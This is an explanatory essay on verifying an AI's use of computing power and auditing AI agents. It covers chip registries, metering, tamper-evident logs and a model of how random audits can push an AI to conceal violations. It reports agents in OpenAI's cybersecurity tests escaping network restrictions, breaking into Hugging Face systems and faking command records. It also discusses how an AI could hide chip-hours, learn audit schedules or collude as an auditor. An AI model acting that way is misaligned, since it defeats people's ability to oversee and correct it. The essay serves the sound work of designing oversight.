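Computing power is easier to check against physical records than most other resources an AI uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that high-end AI chips are fairly specialised and that large numbers of them need a lot of space and power. Data and algorithms are much easier to hide.

An economy with a million chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours available in a year. Suppose meters show that the chips were idle for 5% of that time, or 438 million chip-hours, and the AI's logs list jobs that took 8.2 billion chip-hours. That leaves 122 million, or 1.4% of the total, unexplained. If the meters and logs are accurate only to within 2% of the total, the gap is too small to prove anything. But 2% of the total equals 20,000 chips running all year, enough for eight secret projects that each used 5,000 chips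 for six months. Baker and colleagues describe thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data centre's operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. This is a better standard than a fixed percentage. Suppose people decided that 5,000 chips running unseen for a year would be dangerous. Auditors would need to account for the hours to within 0.5% if there were a million chips, and to within 0.005% if there were 100 million.

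The example ledger has the same problem. A 1% error in 100 units of net output is 1 unit, a third of what people receive. After output doubles ten times, a 1% error is 1,024 units, about ten times the original net output.

Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure of work. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may perform anything from under 1% to about 90% of the operations it could perform in theory. One way to check a declared job is to calculate how long it should have taken:

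chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

A job that would take a million chip-hours at full speed takes 2.5 million at 40% utilisation and 2 million at 50%. An AI that claimed 40% and achieved 50% would have half a million chip-hours to spend on something else. Baker and colleagues recommend that auditors assume high efficiency. Those extra hours would then be unexplained, but so would some of the hours used by an honest operator with slower software. They suggest helping that operator to speed up. An AI that wrote better software than the auditors knew to be possible would be harder to catch, because even the highest efficiency they assumed might be too low.

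### Proposals for independent records

Most recent proposals for monitoring computing power come from work on export controls and treaties, where governments don't trust other people's records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could introduce within about a year. Other researchers have proposed ways to identify AI agents and record what they do.

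| Proposal | What it measures | Who would hold the records | Whether it exists | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Each chip's serial number, owner and location | A government agency | Not yet, though Nvidia is developing location checks | Unregistered chips, or what any chip is doing |
| Data-centre metering | Electricity use and active chip-hours | The site, with inspectors reading the meters there | Ordinary meters do, but tamper-proof systems for this purpose are mostly unbuilt | Which program ran |
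| Cloud providers' reports | Operations supplied to each customer | The provider, with reports to the agency or auditors | Not as a check on exports | Customers who split their work between providers |
| Agent identifiers and transaction records | Which agent acted, and on whose authority | Ideally a gateway, bank or supplier that the agent doesn't control | Only in part | Actions that bypass the record-keeper |

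Chips are separate items, so a registry of them should balance exactly, and auditors can check it without counting every chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. If 2% of a million chips had gone missing, a request for 149 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95). If only 0.1% were missing, the same chance would require a request for about 3,000. This check is far more sensitive than adding up chip-hours, but it works only for chips that someone registered when they left the factory. In an AI-run economy the AI would own the factory, so people would have to count the chips there themselves.

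Auditors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, provided the chip itself sent it. The network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

Inspectors who visit in person are harder to fool, but it is possible. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector would have learned more by switching on the machines than by checking their labels.

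Electricity meters would cover more of an AI-run economy than chip records, since robots and steelworks use power too. But auditors can't convert electricity directly into computation, because the energy used per operation varies with the job, the chip and the cooling. Baker and colleagues also warn of hidden cables and unmetered generators, and suggest checking the meters against the cooling equipment and the heat a building gives off.

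Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each customer's computing use twice a year, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and active time. A customer could stay below any limit by using five providers, so the providers would have to share information. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud.

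All these checks start from sites that the auditors know about. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Baker and colleagues describe six broad methods, two of which depend on employees, who might report a hidden site or contradict each other in interviews. Those two would be of little use if copies of one AI did all the work.

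### Recording what agents do

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) was an early proposal for giving agents identifiers, so that outsiders could tell which agent had acted and who was responsible for it. An identifier is of limited use if the agent also writes the record. In one example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's log lists three emails, but an independent gateway that all the emails had to pass through recorded four. Without the gateway, the log would have looked the same whether the agent had sent three emails or four. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities would have been 1, so studying the log more closely wouldn't have helped tell them apart.

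An agent's software may also record that a user clicked "approve", but if the agent controls that software, the entry doesn't prove that a person agreed to anything. The paper's remedy is a complete list of permissions that the agent can't alter, so that auditors can check each action against it.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict: the action, the circumstances, the rule that applied, who was responsible, and some guarantee that nobody has altered the record. The paper finds that keeping tamper-evident records typically adds a delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, but that many systems lack even the basic requirements. Auditing is harder with several agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a decision may emerge from exchanges between many agents, so that no single log contains the reasoning behind it, and that monitoring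 those exchanges may push agents to use secret codes.

Even if the registry balanced, the meters agreed and no agent had left anything out, auditors would know that a chip was busy but not what the work was for. On a chip, training a new AI and answering a patient's question are both basic arithmetic. Auditors could rerun part of a declared job and check that it gave the same result, which would show what program had run. But a program that teaches robots to handle soft objects without damaging them might be for surgery, picking fruit or restraining people, and auditors would have to see where the robots went to find out which. Physical records can show that an AI has understated its use of computing power, but they can't by themselves show how much of that use served people and how much went to growth.

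### How audits can encourage concealment

In the calculations so far, the amount an AI hides is fixed. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) ask how that amount changes when the AI expects an audit. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it. The company that provides the agent commits in advance to auditing at random with some probability, which the agent knows. The company also decides how heavily violations count against the agent in its training objective.

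In simplified form, let G be what the agent gains by breaking the rules, C the cost of hiding it, D the chance that an audit would still find the evidence, S the sanction and p the probability of an audit. The agent obeys if, for every way of hiding the violation,

p ≥ (G − C) / (D × S)

Suppose the sanction is 100. If an agent doesn't hide a violation, an audit has a 90% chance of discovering it. The agent can reduce that chance to 30% by spending 4. The table compares an agent that would gain 3 from breaking the rules with one that would gain 10.

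| Chance of an audit | Agent that would gain 3 | Agent that would gain 10 | Chance of catching the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 1.8% |
| 5% | Obeys | Violates openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | Obeys | Violates and hides it | 3% |
| 25% | Obeys | Obeys | No violation to catch |

Raising the chance of an audit from 2% to 5% deters the first agent. Raising it to 10% only leads the second to hide its violations, so auditors are less likely to catch it than before. Anyone judging the programme by the number of violations found might think that behaviour had improved.

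Gans and Holden show that rare audits can still deter every kind of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't know in advance whether it will be audited, and the sanction can exceed the loss of the task's reward. In the example, a sanction of 1,000 would deter both agents with audits only 2% of the time. But if the second agent could erase all the evidence at a loss of 4, D would be zero and the agent would gain 6 regardless of the audit rate or the sanction.

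Finding out about audits in advance is nearly as damaging. If the second agent could spend 1 to learn the auditors' plans, it would violate only when no audit was coming. Its expected gain would be 10(1 − p) − 1, so the auditors would have to come at least 90% of the time to deter it, and a larger sanction wouldn't reduce that percentage.

Gans and Holden apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents taking OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Many of the agents already had the answers, by unauthorised means. They kept attacking to defeat a check they expected on how they had got those answers, though OpenAI's grader made no such check. Some developed ways to make a record of their commands appear to show different actions. The evidence of the main violation survived, so Gans and Holden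 conclude that the other two conditions had failed. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away no more than the credit for the task. And because OpenAI had decided in advance how the grader would work, the agents could benefit from learning how it worked.

People auditing an AI-run economy would be in a weaker position than the company in the model, because they might not be able to rewrite the AI's objective. They would then have to threaten something the AI already cared about, such as its electricity supply. If they could no longer cut that off, the sanction S would be zero and audits would deter nothing, however frequent. The best thing they could do before then would be to protect the evidence, for example by installing meters that send readings straight to people and keeping the inspection schedule off any computer the AI could reach.

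Gans and Holden also suggest reducing what an agent gains by breaking the rules, for instance by giving it credit for stopping when it can't do a task legitimately. An auditor could similarly reward an AI for reporting its own discrepancies.

### What to do about a gap

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audits as producing information that others must then use. People would do well to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of finding, because once a gap appears between the accounts and the physical records, they might be tempted to explain it away.

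If auditors checked 1,000 data centres every month and investigated any shortfall of more than twice the typical error, they would have about 270 false alarms a year even if nobody falsified a record. At three times the typical error, they would have about 16, but larger real shortfalls could go undetected. Automatic shutdowns at either threshold would be hard to tolerate.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose starting with requests for clarification, which would probably have been enough at Tokai. If the answers didn't settle the matter, auditors would take more random samples and measurements at the site in question, then ask to see material that is normally confidential. A series of small, ambiguous discrepancies might justify a partial penalty, because otherwise an AI could build a large violation out of many small ones.

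Auditors could also change an allocation and check whether the AI's output still matches its records. In the earlier example, declared jobs took 93.6% of available chip-hours. Suppose auditors switched off a tenth of the chips for a week without warning. The rest could supply at most 90%, so the AI should complete at least 3.8% less of its declared work. If it finished everything on time, it either had chips that nobody had counted or had exaggerated how much computing its jobs took. If it fell behind, that would be weaker evidence that its records were honest, because an AI that understood the test could slow its declared work on purpose.

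In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues propose switching off some or all of the computing clusters during the investigation. They warn that this could have a high economic cost, and in an AI-run economy it might also shut down hospitals. People could begin by halting only the construction of new capacity. In the example ledger, the 3 units would keep coming while the 97 were held back, and a week's pause would set growth back by about a week. That delay is worth accepting if the suspicion is serious, but people can impose it only if they control a switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation.

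A confirmed gap between the accounts and the physical records shows that the accounts are wrong, but not that the AI is indifferent to people. An AI that cares about people might hide a stockpile of vaccines to avoid a panic. If auditors traced 5 missing units to that stockpile, they would reach a different conclusion about the AI's goals than if they traced them to an undeclared weapons factory. In either case, they would have reason to trust its accounts less.

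### Cost, secrecy and AI auditors

The objection that all this would cost too much is stronger for inspections than for records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from AI use for later checks would add around 0.01% to the cost of running the models. Inspecting sites is more expensive, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already lacks the staff and technology to enforce its existing rules. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not fully make up the shortfall. An economy that doubled every year could afford far more inspectors, but the amount to inspect would also double each year, and inspectors can't be trained that fast.

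Secrecy is a more reasonable concern. Detailed records of an AI's work could expose patients' data, trade secrets or instructions for building weapons. Baker and colleagues propose running the checks on computers that both sides physically secure, which would report little more than whether the operator had complied. They also warn that monitoring could concentrate information and power in whoever held the registry and the off switch, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Simple totals, such as the number of chips on a site or the power it draws, reveal much less than the code does, so an AI that refused to disclose even those could less easily cite confidentiality as its reason.

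The most difficult objection is that people might need AI to read the records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the evidence from the Hugging Face incident included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board the agents had set up. The evaluation group METR used AI to analyse this evidence, which cost roughly $400,000, and its investigators still doubted whether the AI's answers were truthful.

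Adding AI to only part of the process can also backfire. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) find in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that when people have to review whatever the AI flags, better detection may produce a backlog instead of deterring violations. If reviewers could handle 100 cases a year, the 270 false alarms above would exceed their capacity and delay the review of any real violations. Reducing false alarms might then help more than catching slightly more violations.

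Auditors could test an AI that reads the records by planting errors in them. If it found 80 of 100, they could estimate that it misses about a fifth of similar errors. An AI that wanted to protect the one running the economy might report only the planted errors, so those would have to look like real ones. Using models from different developers would help only if the models didn't miss the same errors and had no reason to cooperate. People could do some of the checking without AI by choosing a few hundred chips at random, switching them on and reading the power meters themselves.
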